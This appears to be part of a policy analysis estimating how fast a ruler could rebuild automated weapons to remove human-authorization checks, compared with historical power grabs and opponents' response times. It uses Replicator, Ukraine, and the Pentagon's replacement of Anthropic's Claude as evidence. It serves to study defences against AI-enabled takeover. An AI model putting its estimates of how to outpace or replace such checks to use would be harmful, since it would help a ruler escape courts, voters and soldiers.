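Suppose the 18 months divide as in the first column below. In the second column, AI does the design and software ten times faster. In the third, it also halves production time and cuts a month from testing.

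| Stage (invented figures, in months) | Without AI | Faster design and software | Faster production and testing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Software | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Production | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Testing | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stationing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total (R) | 18 | 11.7 | 7.7 |

Even if design and software took no time, R would still be 11 months. But opponents can lose their chance long before R nears zero. If half of the rebuild is hidden, a court that needs 4 months finishes 5 months early in the first column, just under 2 months early in the second, and a few days late in the third.

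The table assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends. In practice, engineers can write software while the factory is making the weapons, which shortens the rebuild without AI to 14 months. A tenfold speedup in design and software then saves only 2.7 months, all of it from design, because the software work was not adding to the total time.

A ruler can also skip some of the testing, but he might then order twice as many weapons to be safe, and the factory would need more time to build them.

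### Software, control hardware or whole weapons

The number of these stages a ruler has to go through depends on how the check is built into the weapons. If new software is enough to produce unchecked force, he can skip production, and the weapons are already at their bases with people who know how to run them. He then needs only some programming and testing, which might take weeks, or days if the state controls the software and has loyal engineers. If R is one month, a court that needs 4 months is 3 months late even if it hears of the project on the first day. The argument from delay fails in this case, and the delay loses most of its deterrent effect on opportunists. AI makes this worse because programming is the work it speeds up most.

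If the ruler has to replace control hardware, someone must physically refit each machine he wants to use. Suppose he has 5,000 drones and needs 500. New parts take 5 months to design, make and test, and five workshops can each refit 10 drones a week. The 500 are ready 10 weeks after the parts arrive, so R is a little over 7 months. Refitting the whole fleet would take nearly two years, so opponents who base their estimate on it would greatly overestimate how long they have. More workshops would shorten the refit but not the wait for parts, and they would add technicians who might reveal the work.

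Building whole weapons usually takes longest because it involves every stage. The time depends heavily on whether the country already has a suitable factory. A state that exports drones could switch a production line to a new model much faster than a state that has never made them could start production. A ruler might also buy weapons without the check from a foreign government, in which case the rebuild time, R, would mostly be spent on negotiation, shipping and training. A domestic engineering standard can't prevent such a purchase, though an import law might slow it down.

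A ruler will presumably take the fastest route open to him, so R is the shortest of these times. If new weapons would take three years, control hardware seven months and a software change two weeks, R is two weeks.

### Replicator and its successors

The Pentagon's Replicator programme gives some idea of how slowly a rich country can acquire new weapons in peacetime. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced it in August 2023. She wanted thousands of cheap autonomous systems in service within 18 to 24 months, by August 2025 at the latest. The programme had the attention of the department's leaders and roughly $1 billion over two budget years. When the deadline came, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds.

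Design can explain only part of the shortfall, because the Pentagon mostly chose products that already existed. One of its first choices was the Switchblade 600, an attack drone that its maker was already selling. According to press accounts, the causes were slow manufacturing, unreliable systems and the difficulty of finding software that could control many drones from different companies. Better AI might have helped with the software but probably much less with the manufacturing.

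Whether Replicator suggests an R of more than two years depends on how much force a ruler needs. A few hundred drones could not hold a large capital against an army, but they might protect a palace if the rest of the army did nothing. Pentagon officials also were not trying to seize power, so they could accept a delay that a conspirator would have fought harder to avoid.

Replicator's work passed to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and the programmes that followed have much higher targets. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to buy small drones in bulk and treat them more like ammunition than aircraft. His Drone Dominance programme, with about $1 billion, had a goal of tens of thousands of drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said in November 2025 that the army hoped to buy at least a million within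 two to three years. At the time, it was buying about 50,000 a year.

These are targets, and Replicator's record is a reason not to assume they will be met. Most of the drones are also simple machines that a person flies by remote control. But if the purchases succeed, the United States will have factories that can make hundreds of thousands of drones a year, and much of the production stage would already be complete for a later president who wanted unchecked force.

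### Ukraine as the fast case

Ukraine had only a few drone makers when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. In December 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky promised a million drones for the following year. Officials later put 2024 output at more than 2 million, and the defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Outsiders cannot easily check these wartime government figures, but they are far higher than anything attempted under Replicator.

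At 2 million a year, factories make about 5,500 drones a day. A ruler who controlled the factories could have 10,000 drones in two days, so production would add little to R. The remaining delay would come from the software, the trials and the people needed to run the drones.

Ukraine expanded production quickly for reasons that mostly don't apply to a ruler arming against his own population. The country was fighting for its survival, so hundreds of firms, volunteers and donors wanted the work to succeed. The state relaxed its purchasing rules. Manufacturers could import cheap motors, batteries and electronics, many of them from China, and soldiers tested new models in battle within days and reported problems. For much of the period, a lack of money limited output more than a lack of factory space did. A ruler who wanted secrecy would have to do without so many helpers and the open competition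 that sped up the industry.

Ukraine also acquired less automated force than its drone output suggests. Most of the drones are small, carry one explosive charge and need a human pilot, who can refuse an order. Removing that check would require software that can find targets and act without a pilot. Even then, a drone that can hit a vehicle in a field may not be useful for controlling a crowd. Ukraine is therefore good evidence that factories can grow very quickly, but much weaker evidence about how long the rest of a rebuild would take.

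### How long the Pentagon took to replace Anthropic

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government wanted to remove limits on its use of AI and had to replace the product to do so. Anthropic's Claude models had been in classified US networks since June 2024. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for the first and that the second would violate fundamental rights.

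After the talks failed on February 27, 2026, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security. He allowed six months for a handover to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), which put the deadline at August 27. Breaking Defense (2026) later obtained two nearly identical memos from the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies. The March 6 memo gave 180 days, until September 2, and the April 2 memo restarted the 180 days, extending the deadline to September 29.

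The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately. The March memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) described an exemption for critical work where "no viable alternative exists". Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran.

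Finding other suppliers was much quicker. By May 1, about two months after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90 per cent of the work had moved. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that Maven, the intelligence platform Palantir runs for the Pentagon, had switched "months ago".

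MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report, gives a different account. It cites several people familiar with the work who said that the department was still using Claude in the last days of September, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven. The Pentagon announced on October 5 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than five weeks past his original deadline. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are "not just plug and play".

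*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, claimed the change had no operational impact. Sankar has an interest in saying so, since his company runs the platform. An unnamed official was less positive about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. He told Vincent that he got as much done in twenty minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where he could neither build AI agents nor connect the AI to his inbox. A department can install a replacement well before it is as useful as the system it replaced.

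Anthropic's legal fight over its designation as a supply chain risk continues. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled for the company on August 27 and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation two to one. Both rulings can stand because they involve different statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in the California case concerns the risk of sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person". The Pentagon may therefore continue to exclude Claude.

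On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude, at a discount that Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* dates to October 27.

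According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court in the Washington ruling accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, leading to deaths. A president could make the same complaint about an authorization check that makes a weapon wait for three officials' approval, and could quote the ruling when ordering the replacement. His case would be weaker, since those officials are part of the state and Anthropic is not.

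### Why swapping a supplier is only a partial parallel

The seven months were the time it took to remove one company's software from a very large organisation, which is a different task from the one facing a ruler who wants unchecked force. Claude sorted intelligence, helped to identify possible targets and drafted briefs. Weapons did not depend on it to fire, and the Pentagon did not have to build any drones to stop using it.

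*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, by Wei and Shu (2026), proposes a layered military system. Interchangeable commercial AI models produce analysis in one layer, while a separate authorization layer, which belongs to the state, ensures that no important action goes ahead on a model's output alone. The paper is a conceptual design and reports no experiment. In such a system, the Pentagon could replace every model and the approval requirement would remain. The design has a drawback for a ruler's opponents, however. Wei and Shu want the state to control the rules so that no supplier can dictate them, which would also keep suppliers from restraining a ruler who controls the state.

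A ruler's rebuild could take longer than the Pentagon's replacement of Claude did. Several companies were already selling models that could do Claude's job, but a ruler may find no unchecked version of his weapons for sale. The Pentagon could also send memos to every contractor and discuss its progress with reporters, which a ruler would avoid if he wanted to keep the rebuild secret.

A rebuild could also be quicker. The Pentagon had to remove Claude from systems across the whole department during a war, without interrupting operations. A ruler would need to rebuild only the force he plans to use and could leave the rest of the fleet as it is. If the Pentagon's first agreements with new suppliers are the better comparison, the estimate is closer to two months than seven, although working software would still have to be put into service after the agreements were signed.

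The next swap will probably be faster. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake and that the Pentagon now wants several. Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, so that no single company can build a hidden loyalty into all of it. Having several suppliers also makes it easier to drop one that refuses, but it doesn't weaken a check built into the weapon's hardware.

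### Three estimates

The ranges below are inferred from these cases, none of which involves a ruler replacing checked weapons. Which row applies depends more on the design of the check than on the quality of the AI. If new software can replace the check, the first row applies, however large the fleet is. If the check is anchored in hardware, the middle row may apply. The long estimate requires much more, including that the country has no suitable factory or foreign seller and that the ruler is willing to wait for a large force.

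The last column assumes that AI makes design and software work ten times faster and does not speed up anything else. Its middle and long estimates apply a cut of about a third, taken from the hypothetical 18-month example, so this column is rougher than the others.

| Estimate of R | Assumptions | Closest evidence | R with faster design and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: days to 3 months | New software is enough. The state controls it, and the weapons, operators and bases are in place. | The Pentagon agreed terms with new AI suppliers in about 2 months. | Days to weeks |
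| Middle: 6 to 18 months | The ruler must replace control hardware, or an existing factory can make new weapons. He needs only part of the fleet and keeps the trials short. | The Pentagon took about 7 months to stop using Claude. Ukraine reported twice the output it had planned for 2024. | About 4 to 12 months |
| Long: 2 to 4 years | The ruler needs new weapons, new production lines and a large force, and he follows peacetime purchasing rules with full trials. | Replicator delivered hundreds of systems in 24 months instead of thousands. | About 16 to 31 months |

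## How quickly rulers have consolidated power

Even a rebuild of 6 to 18 months gives courts and legislators little chance to act if the ruler can put himself beyond legal removal much sooner. Some rulers have done this in one night, while others took years.

### What the datasets count

The broadest collection covers incumbent takeovers, meaning any large expansion of power by a sitting leader, sudden or gradual, in a democracy or an autocracy. In *Incumbent takeovers*, Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) combined 11 earlier datasets with their own research and list 495 takeover events by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. They also estimate the year each takeover began, the time leading up to it and how long it lasted. That is almost 1.8 events per leader, so at least some leaders took power in several steps, as the dictator does in Svolik's model.

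Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) covers only self-coups, the rapid kind of power grab. It lists 147 between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 candidates that did not fully meet his criteria. He says scholars disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened. His data include a flashpoint date for each event, which shows when the crisis broke but not how long the ruler needed to secure his new position.

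Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in a single night in 1992, in a self-coup. Hugo Chávez took over Venezuela gradually, spending a decade loosening the limits on his power. A ruler could start rebuilding automated force during either kind of takeover.

### Why the success rates disagree

In Asia Times, the political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright report that elected leaders have attempted 46 self-coups since 1945 and that more than four out of five succeeded. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, finds 64 successes in 83 attempts, or 77 per cent. *Rogue Presidents*, a column in Kashmir Times, claims instead that most people who attempt a self-coup fail.

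The two academic figures describe largely different events, so their apparent agreement does not confirm either one. Zhu counts a leader only if he tries to stay in office beyond his original limit. Changing the constitution so that he can stand again counts, even if the legislature and the courts approve. Chin and Wright leave such cases out because the procedure is lawful, and they give the example of Evo Morales in Bolivia in 2017. Attempts to allow re-election are the largest group in Zhu's data, with 37 of the 83 cases.

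Zhu's rule also leaves out leaders who seized more power without extending their time in office. The rule removed 229 of the 279 cases that Zhu took from Baturo and Tolstrup's dataset. Fujimori closed Congress, but Zhu counts his case only from the 1993 constitution, which let him run again. A president who built unchecked force in the first year of his first term would not appear in these data until he extended his time in office.

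Success also varies with the method. Leaders who tried to make re-election possible succeeded 26 times out of 37, or 70 per cent. All 28 who removed term limits, became president for life, delayed or cancelled elections, or installed a figurehead succeeded. Zhu attributes this to the balance of power, since leaders break the rules openly when they already control the courts, the legislature and the armed forces. The high rate therefore doesn't mean that an average president could successfully cancel an election.

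Some of the groups are so small that classifying one case differently can change the result. Zhu's table lists three leaders who refused to accept an election defeat, all of whom failed, but the text mentions four attempts and one success. The table also counts all seven life presidencies as successes, although the text calls Sukarno's attempt in Indonesia in 1963 a failure. Sukarno did get the title but lost power within four years, so whether he succeeded depends on how long a success has to last. The newspaper column's claim would be easier to defend if success meant keeping power until the leader chose to give it up.

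Another problem is that nobody knows how many rulers planned a self-coup and dropped the idea. Counting them could lower the success rate considerably. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry of coups since 1945, lists 472 coups that succeeded, 408 that failed and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent with them. Leaders deterred by the prospect of a long rebuild would also be missing from the record of self-coups, so a high success rate among those who went ahead is not evidence against the opportunism argument.

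### When the clock starts and stops

A consolidation of power has no natural start or end date, so scholars who agree on the facts can still get very different durations. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, compare their own data on regimes with an earlier dataset. The earlier dataset records a single regime in Iran from 1925 until the Shah fled in 1979. Djuve and colleagues divide the same period into three regimes, with breaks at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Where the two datasets overlap, the newer one has 925 regimes and the earlier one has 487.

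Dating events to the day still leaves some ambiguity. The same paper's timeline dates the Iranian coup to August 15, 1953, while its text dates it to August 19. Both dates are defensible, because a first attempt failed on the night of August 15 and a second succeeded four days later.

When a ruler's consolidation of power ends depends on whose control the ruler is escaping. Augusto Pinochet and his fellow officers ended Chile's democracy in a day when they overthrew the elected government in 1973. Pinochet was then only the first among several generals, and Baturo and Tolstrup, in *Personalism and Executive Takeovers*, date his personal rule from 1978, about five years later.

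Many datasets record only the year, which is too coarse to compare with the time a rebuild takes. A takeover that starts in one calendar year and ends in the next would be counted as one year, though it may have lasted two days or almost two years. That figure therefore can't show whether the ruler would have finished before an 18-month rebuild was complete.

Individual cases with exact dates are more useful. In the five below, the period measured starts with the ruler's first major step in office, or with his appointment if he began at once. It ends when the people with the legal power to remove him could no longer realistically use it. The end date is a judgement, so the table also gives a later one that a reasonable historian might prefer. All five rulers succeeded, which is why people study them, so these cases show how fast a consolidation can be but not how often one fails.

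### Germany, 1933–34

Adolf Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933. On March 23, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let his government make laws on its own. Political Wire's *How Hitler Dismantled a Democracy in 53 Days* (2025) quotes the historian Timothy Ryback, who says the process took "one month, three weeks, two days, eight hours, and 40 minutes".

Before the vote on the Enabling Act, a decree of February 4 had restricted the press and public meetings. The parliament building burned on February 27, and the next day another decree suspended basic civil liberties. Many historians consider this decree more important than the Act, and counting to it instead would cut the time to 29 days. According to *53 Days*, publisher Grove Atlantic's account of Ryback's book, the government had also taken control of the country's seventeen federated states and its central bank before the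 vote.

Hitler's consolidation of power can arguably be dated much later, to the summer of 1934. The Enabling Act left President Paul von Hindenburg's powers intact, so he could still dismiss the chancellor, and the army had not sworn loyalty to Hitler. In June 1934 Hindenburg threatened to hand control to the army. Starting on June 30, Hitler had the leaders of his own stormtroopers, the SA, killed. GZERO Media's *The night Hitler consolidated totalitarian power* treats that purge as the decisive moment. When Hindenburg died on August 2, Hitler took over the presidency, and soldiers swore an oath to him personally. That was 18 months after his appointment. The invented rebuild in the earlier examples also takes 18 months, but this is a coincidence.

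Hitler came to office with armed followers. The Nazi Party had formed the SA by the end of 1921, and by January 1933 the SA had several hundred thousand members, while the peace treaty limited the army to 100,000. In February Hermann Göring, who controlled the Prussian police, enrolled tens of thousands of SA and SS men as auxiliary officers.

Other politicians had done some of the preparation for Hitler. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler and the Nazi Rise to Power, 1918–1933* describes how Chancellor Heinrich Brüning and Hindenburg began to bypass parliament with emergency decrees in July 1930. Two years later, Chancellor Franz von Papen lifted a ban on the SA and took over the government of Prussia, where about 60 per cent of Germans lived. Ryback's *How Hitler Used Democracy to Take Power* (2024) counts 19 laws and two emergency decrees between December 1930 and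 April 1931. By the end of 1932, there were 59 decrees and five laws.

Hitler had made his intentions known. In September 1930 he told a court that he would destroy democracy by constitutional means, and a few days after his appointment he repeated the aim to army leaders in private. Against the Current's *Hitler’s First Six Months in Power* reports that two daughters of General Hammerstein-Equord, both Communists, worked to get a transcript of his remarks to Moscow. The liberal politician Theodor Heuss had published a book about the danger in 1932. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *How Hitler Created A Dictatorship in 53 Days* recounts that he then voted for the Enabling Act, hoping it would bind Hitler to the existing legal system.

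All this was less clear at the time than it can seem in hindsight. The Nazis lost votes in November 1932, so an informed German could have ended the year believing that the worst was over. According to The New York Review of Books, Ryback wrote an earlier book, *Takeover*, to recount the last six months of Hitler's rise as people reported and perceived it at the time. Estimates of how early opponents could have acted should also be based on how events looked then.

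### Italy, 1922–26

Benito Mussolini became prime minister on October 31, 1922, after his armed squads marched on Rome and King Victor Emmanuel III refused to sign a decree of martial law. Fascists held 35 of the 535 seats in the Chamber of Deputies, and Mussolini governed in a coalition. Italy had opposition parties and newspapers for more than two years afterward.

In June 1924, Fascists murdered the Socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti. Most opposition deputies walked out of parliament and hoped that the king would dismiss Mussolini, but the king did nothing. On January 3, 1925, Mussolini told the deputies that he took responsibility for what had happened and dared them to act, and the police began closing opposition groups. His government banned the other parties and expelled their deputies in November 1926. Counting from Mussolini's appointment as prime minister in October 1922, the consolidation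 took 26 months if it ended with the speech and about 48 if it ended with the ban.

Fascist squads had been attacking Socialist offices and trade unions since late 1920, so it was public knowledge that Mussolini had a loyal force and would use it. He later made the squads a state militia. The king kept his legal power to dismiss the prime minister, but using it was unrealistic for eighteen years. That changed within weeks in July 1943, when the Allies landed in Sicily and Mussolini's own party council turned against him, and the king dismissed him.

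### Peru, 1992–93

On the night of April 5, 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru announced that he was dissolving Congress and suspending the constitution, and soldiers occupied the main public buildings. Members of Congress met elsewhere, declared the presidency vacant and swore in the vice-president, Máximo San Román, on April 21. The army ignored them. Congress took 16 days to replace Fujimori on paper, but removing him legally had been unrealistic since the first night.

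Fujimori had no party militia and relied on the regular army. He prepared for the coup by putting a loyal general, Nicolás Hermoza, in command of the army a few months earlier. Some officers had drafted a plan for authoritarian government before Fujimori's election in 1990, but the magazine *Oiga* did not publish it until 1993, after the coup. The conflict between the president and Congress was public, and a careful observer might have worried about the change of commander, but could not have worked out the date of the coup from either.

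If consolidation ended with the new constitution, as in Zhu's coding, it took almost 19 months from the first step until voters approved the constitution on October 31, 1993. Opponents who relied on the old Congress had much less time to act.

### Venezuela, 1999–2009

On February 2, 1999, the day he took office, Chávez ordered a referendum on an assembly to write a new constitution. His supporters won nearly all the seats, and voters approved the new constitution in December. In 2004 his allies in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32, and that December they filled the new seats with his supporters. After that, a legal challenge to his rule was unlikely to succeed, though he still had to win elections. He abolished his term limit by referendum in February 2009.

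Consolidation took about 70 months if it ended with the court's expansion, or ten years if it ended with the removal of term limits. Both dates are more open to dispute than those for the other countries, because voters could still defeat him after 2004 and did so once.

Chávez, a former army officer, had led a failed coup in 1992 and later campaigned openly for a new constitution, so outsiders knew he was willing to use force and wanted different rules. But he could not count on the whole army. Part of it removed him for two days in April 2002, and another part brought him back.

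### Tunisia, 2021–22

Kais Saied's self-coup, which began in July 2021, unfolded over months, though Chin and Wright describe it in a single sentence in which he dismisses parliament and the judiciary. On July 25 he suspended parliament and dismissed the prime minister, and the army blocked the entrance to the parliament building. He announced on September 22 that he would rule by decree. He replaced the council that oversees judges in February 2022, dissolved parliament in March and won a referendum on a new constitution in July.

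Tunisia's 2014 constitution required a constitutional court, which would have helped decide whether an emergency could continue and whether to remove a president. Rival parties had never managed to appoint all its judges, and in spring 2021 Saied refused to sign a bill that would have made the appointments easier. He claimed command of the police as well as the army. Legal removal was therefore doubtful from the first night, but the date in the table is September 22 because until then he could claim that his measures were temporary.

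Saied had no force of his own, but the army and police obeyed him as president. Outsiders had an unusually specific warning in May 2021, when the news site Middle East Eye published a leaked memo to his chief of staff describing how Saied could use emergency powers to take control. Saied said he could not be responsible for a document somebody else had written. Two months later, he did much of what the memo proposed.

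### What these speeds do to the margin

| Country | First step | Legal removal became unrealistic | Time taken | Later possible end date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | January 30, 1933 | March 23, 1933 (Enabling Act) | Under 2 months | August 2, 1934 (Hindenburg's death) | 18 months |
| Italy | October 31, 1922 | January 3, 1925 (Mussolini's speech) | 26 months | November 1926 (ban on other parties) | 48 months |
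| Peru | April 5, 1992 | The same night | Hours | October 31, 1993 (new constitution) | 19 months |
| Venezuela | February 2, 1999 | December 2004 (new judges) | 70 months | February 2009 (end of term limits) | 10 years |
| Tunisia | July 25, 2021 | September 22, 2021 (rule by decree) | 2 months | July 25, 2022 (new constitution) | 12 months |

Let C be the time a ruler needs, from his first open step, to put himself beyond legal removal. Suppose he takes that step as soon as opponents discover the rebuild. Those who rely on the law then have until the weapons are ready or until he is beyond their reach, whichever comes first:

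margin = min(R − H, C) − T

In the earlier example of an 18-month rebuild hidden for 10 months, a court that needed 4 months to act had 4 months to spare. If the ruler can consolidate power in 2 months, roughly the German and Tunisian speed, the court acts 2 months too late. At the Peruvian speed, the court has no time to act. At the Italian or Venezuelan speed, the weapons are ready before the ruler has secured his position, so the court still has 4 months to spare.

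Making the check harder to replace would not give the court more time in the fast cases. If engineers doubled the rebuild time to 36 months, the court would still have only 2 months to act after the discovery. A longer rebuild would help opponents who do not need a working court or legislature, such as soldiers who refuse orders, because the ruler would depend on them for longer.

### Whether preparation explains the speed

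All three fast rulers benefited from something that happened before the measured period began. Counting from those earlier events, Peru took about four months from Fujimori's change of army commander, and Tunisia took five from Saied's claim to command the police. Germany took eight months from Papen's seizure of Prussia, or 30 from Hitler's statement in court. All of these except the 30 months are still much shorter than an 18-month rebuild.

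The rulers did not do all of this themselves. Brüning, Hindenburg and Papen governed by decree for their own reasons, and Tunisia's parties left the constitutional court empty because they quarrelled. Only Fujimori looks much like the ruler described earlier, who prepares in advance. Opponents can deal with an inherited weakness more easily than a secret plan, because they can see that a court has no judges years before anybody takes advantage of it, and they can appoint judges without having to prove what the president intends.

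Some rulers consolidated power slowly despite their preparation. Mussolini had armed squads, but he had few parliamentary deputies and needed the king's tolerance. Chávez had wanted power since at least 1992, but his army was divided. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had troops but apparently no prior support from his party's leaders when he declared martial law in December 2024, and his attempt collapsed within hours. Chin and Wright say that most self-coups that fail do so because military and party leaders defect. The most important factor may be whether the ruler has secured the people who could stop him. Five successes and one failure are too few to prove this, but they give opponents a reason to watch appointments as closely as factories.

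A ruler's opponents should not wait for an emergency declaration before they act. Chin and Wright found that only a quarter of self-coup attempts in democracies involved one.

### Whether slow takeovers gave opponents real chances

Italy's opposition had almost seven months between Matteotti's murder and Mussolini's speech. The government was unpopular during that time, and the opposition had a real chance, but it depended on the king, who could have dismissed Mussolini at any moment and did not want to. Chávez's opponents in Venezuela had more chances and used several of them, including a 2004 recall vote that he survived. In December 2007 voters rejected constitutional changes that would have ended his term limit. Fourteen months later, he held another vote on term limits and won.

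A ruler who can retry a failed step is much more likely to succeed. If opponents have a 60 per cent chance of blocking each attempt, a ruler who needs only one step and can try it three times has about a 78 per cent chance of success. If he instead needs three different steps and gets only one attempt at each, his chance falls to about 6 per cent. A court that cancels a weapons contract may face repeated attempts, because the ruler can order the same weapons again under another name. Opponents gain much more if the ruling closes the factory for good.

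The Latin American cases in Zhu's data suggest that resistance can also grow as a ruler repeatedly tries to stay in office. Carlos Menem of Argentina won the right to one re-election in 1994, but in 1999 the supreme court unanimously rejected his attempt to run again. In Nicaragua, by contrast, the supreme court let Daniel Ortega run in 2011, and the legislature abolished term limits three years later. Whether more time helped the opponents or the ruler depended on whether the court was still independent.

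Slow takeovers are also harder to recognise. Zhu argues that legal methods such as constitutional amendments make open resistance less common and harder to organise. Venezuelans in 1999 could see every step Chávez took and still disagree in good faith about whether he was reforming a discredited system or dismantling a democracy. Under such conditions, a takeover can go unrecognised for years.

### The forces these rulers already had

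All five rulers relied on people, so none had to wait for their forces to be manufactured. Hitler and Mussolini had party militias, and Fujimori and Saied had armies that obeyed them on the night they seized power. Chávez had the support of enough of the army to survive a coup. A ruler in any of these positions could take power without unchecked force. A rebuild delay would not have stopped Fujimori on April 5, but it would have kept him dependent afterwards on soldiers who might turn against him. Some of them tried to overthrow him that November and failed.

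If checked machines have replaced most of the soldiers, a president who wanted to occupy Congress overnight would need either the approval of several officials or enough loyal people to do it without the machines. Without either, he could not copy Fujimori, and his C would probably be much longer than a few hours. He could still copy Chávez, who consolidated power mostly through votes and appointments. The short times in the table are therefore a fair guide to a ruler who has kept a loyal human guard, but they are probably too short for one whose only soldiers are machines that he cannot command alone.

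## How long elections, courts, protest, defection and foreign pressure take

Each form of opposition needs its own estimate of T, the response time, because response times vary so widely that an average would mean little. In 1993 Guatemala's president lost office a week after he tried to rule without Congress, while Hungary's voters took sixteen years to remove Viktor Orbán.

Past cases also understate how long opponents would take to respond to a hidden rebuild. Most of the times below are measured from an open act, such as a president declaring martial law on television, which the whole country knows about that night. A weapons contract may sit in a budget for months before anyone can explain to a judge or potential protesters why it matters, so these times are closer to a minimum for a rebuild.

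### Elections

Most voters cannot choose when elections are held. Suppose terms last 48 months, a handover takes 2 months, and opponents discover the rebuild at a random point in the term. On average, they then wait 24 months for the next vote and 26 for a new government. If the weapons will be ready 6 months after the discovery, the chance that a vote and a handover both happen by then is 4 in 48, or about 8 per cent. If the weapons will be ready after 18 months, the chance is about 33 per cent. A ruler who starts just after an election can make both chances much lower.

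Poland's Law and Justice party came to power in late 2015 and began taking control of the courts and public media. Voters re-elected it in 2019, then took away its majority on October 15, 2023, about eight years after it came to power. Donald Tusk became prime minister 59 days later, partly because the president first let the losing party try to form a government. Repairing the damage has taken longer. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, still scores Poland below its 2015 level.

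Hungary took twice as long. Orbán became prime minister in 2010 and won again in 2014, 2018 and 2022. Nord and colleagues have classed the country since 2018 as an electoral autocracy, meaning that its multiparty elections fell short of democratic standards. The opposition still won the election of April 12, 2026, and took office 27 days later, on May 9, according to the Hungarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Péter Magyar is the Prime Minister of Hungary*. Magyar's Tisza party was reported to have 138 of the 199 seats on election night (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, 2026, *Hungary election*) and had 141 when parliament met (Kiss and Konya, 2026, *Péter Magyar sworn-in as Hungary's new prime minister after landslide April election*).

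The handover was quick because Orbán accepted the result. People had doubted that he would, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that the worry faded when he congratulated Magyar surprisingly early in the evening. We can't know whether he would have done the same if he had commanded an army of machines. Magyar did not gain control of everything at once. Kiss and Konya describe how, in his first speech as prime minister, he called on senior office-holders from the Orbán years to resign by May 31, beginning with the president. If the officials who approve the use of automated weapons had long fixed terms, a new government might inherit officials chosen by the old ruler.

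Some constitutions allow an earlier vote. South Korea must elect a new president within 60 days of removing one, and it held its most recent such election on June 3, 2025, six months after the martial law declaration that led to the previous president's removal. A parliament that can dismiss the government by a simple vote may be faster. But a court or legislature has to force the early election, so the total response time includes the time that body takes to act.

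Venezuela's election of July 28, 2024 is the better test of what a vote achieves when the ruler refuses to leave office. The electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner with a little over half the vote and never published results by polling station. The opposition had prepared for this by having volunteers collect the printed tally sheets. Within days it posted sheets from more than four-fifths of the voting machines online, which gave its candidate, Edmundo González, about two-thirds of the vote.

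Evidence of how people had voted came out quickly, but Maduro did not give up power. The defence minister and the senior commanders declared their loyalty to him, the police arrested about two thousand people, and González left for Spain in September. Maduro began a new term in January 2025 and stayed in power until US forces seized him on January 3, 2026, more than 17 months after the election. Even then, his vice-president took over rather than González.

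Venezuela's soldiers were human and could have changed sides, as part of the army did for two days in 2002. Unchecked automated force would remove that possibility. A ruler who lost an election after rebuilding this force might therefore stay in office, as in Venezuela, when the same ruler would have left a year earlier, as in Hungary.

### Courts

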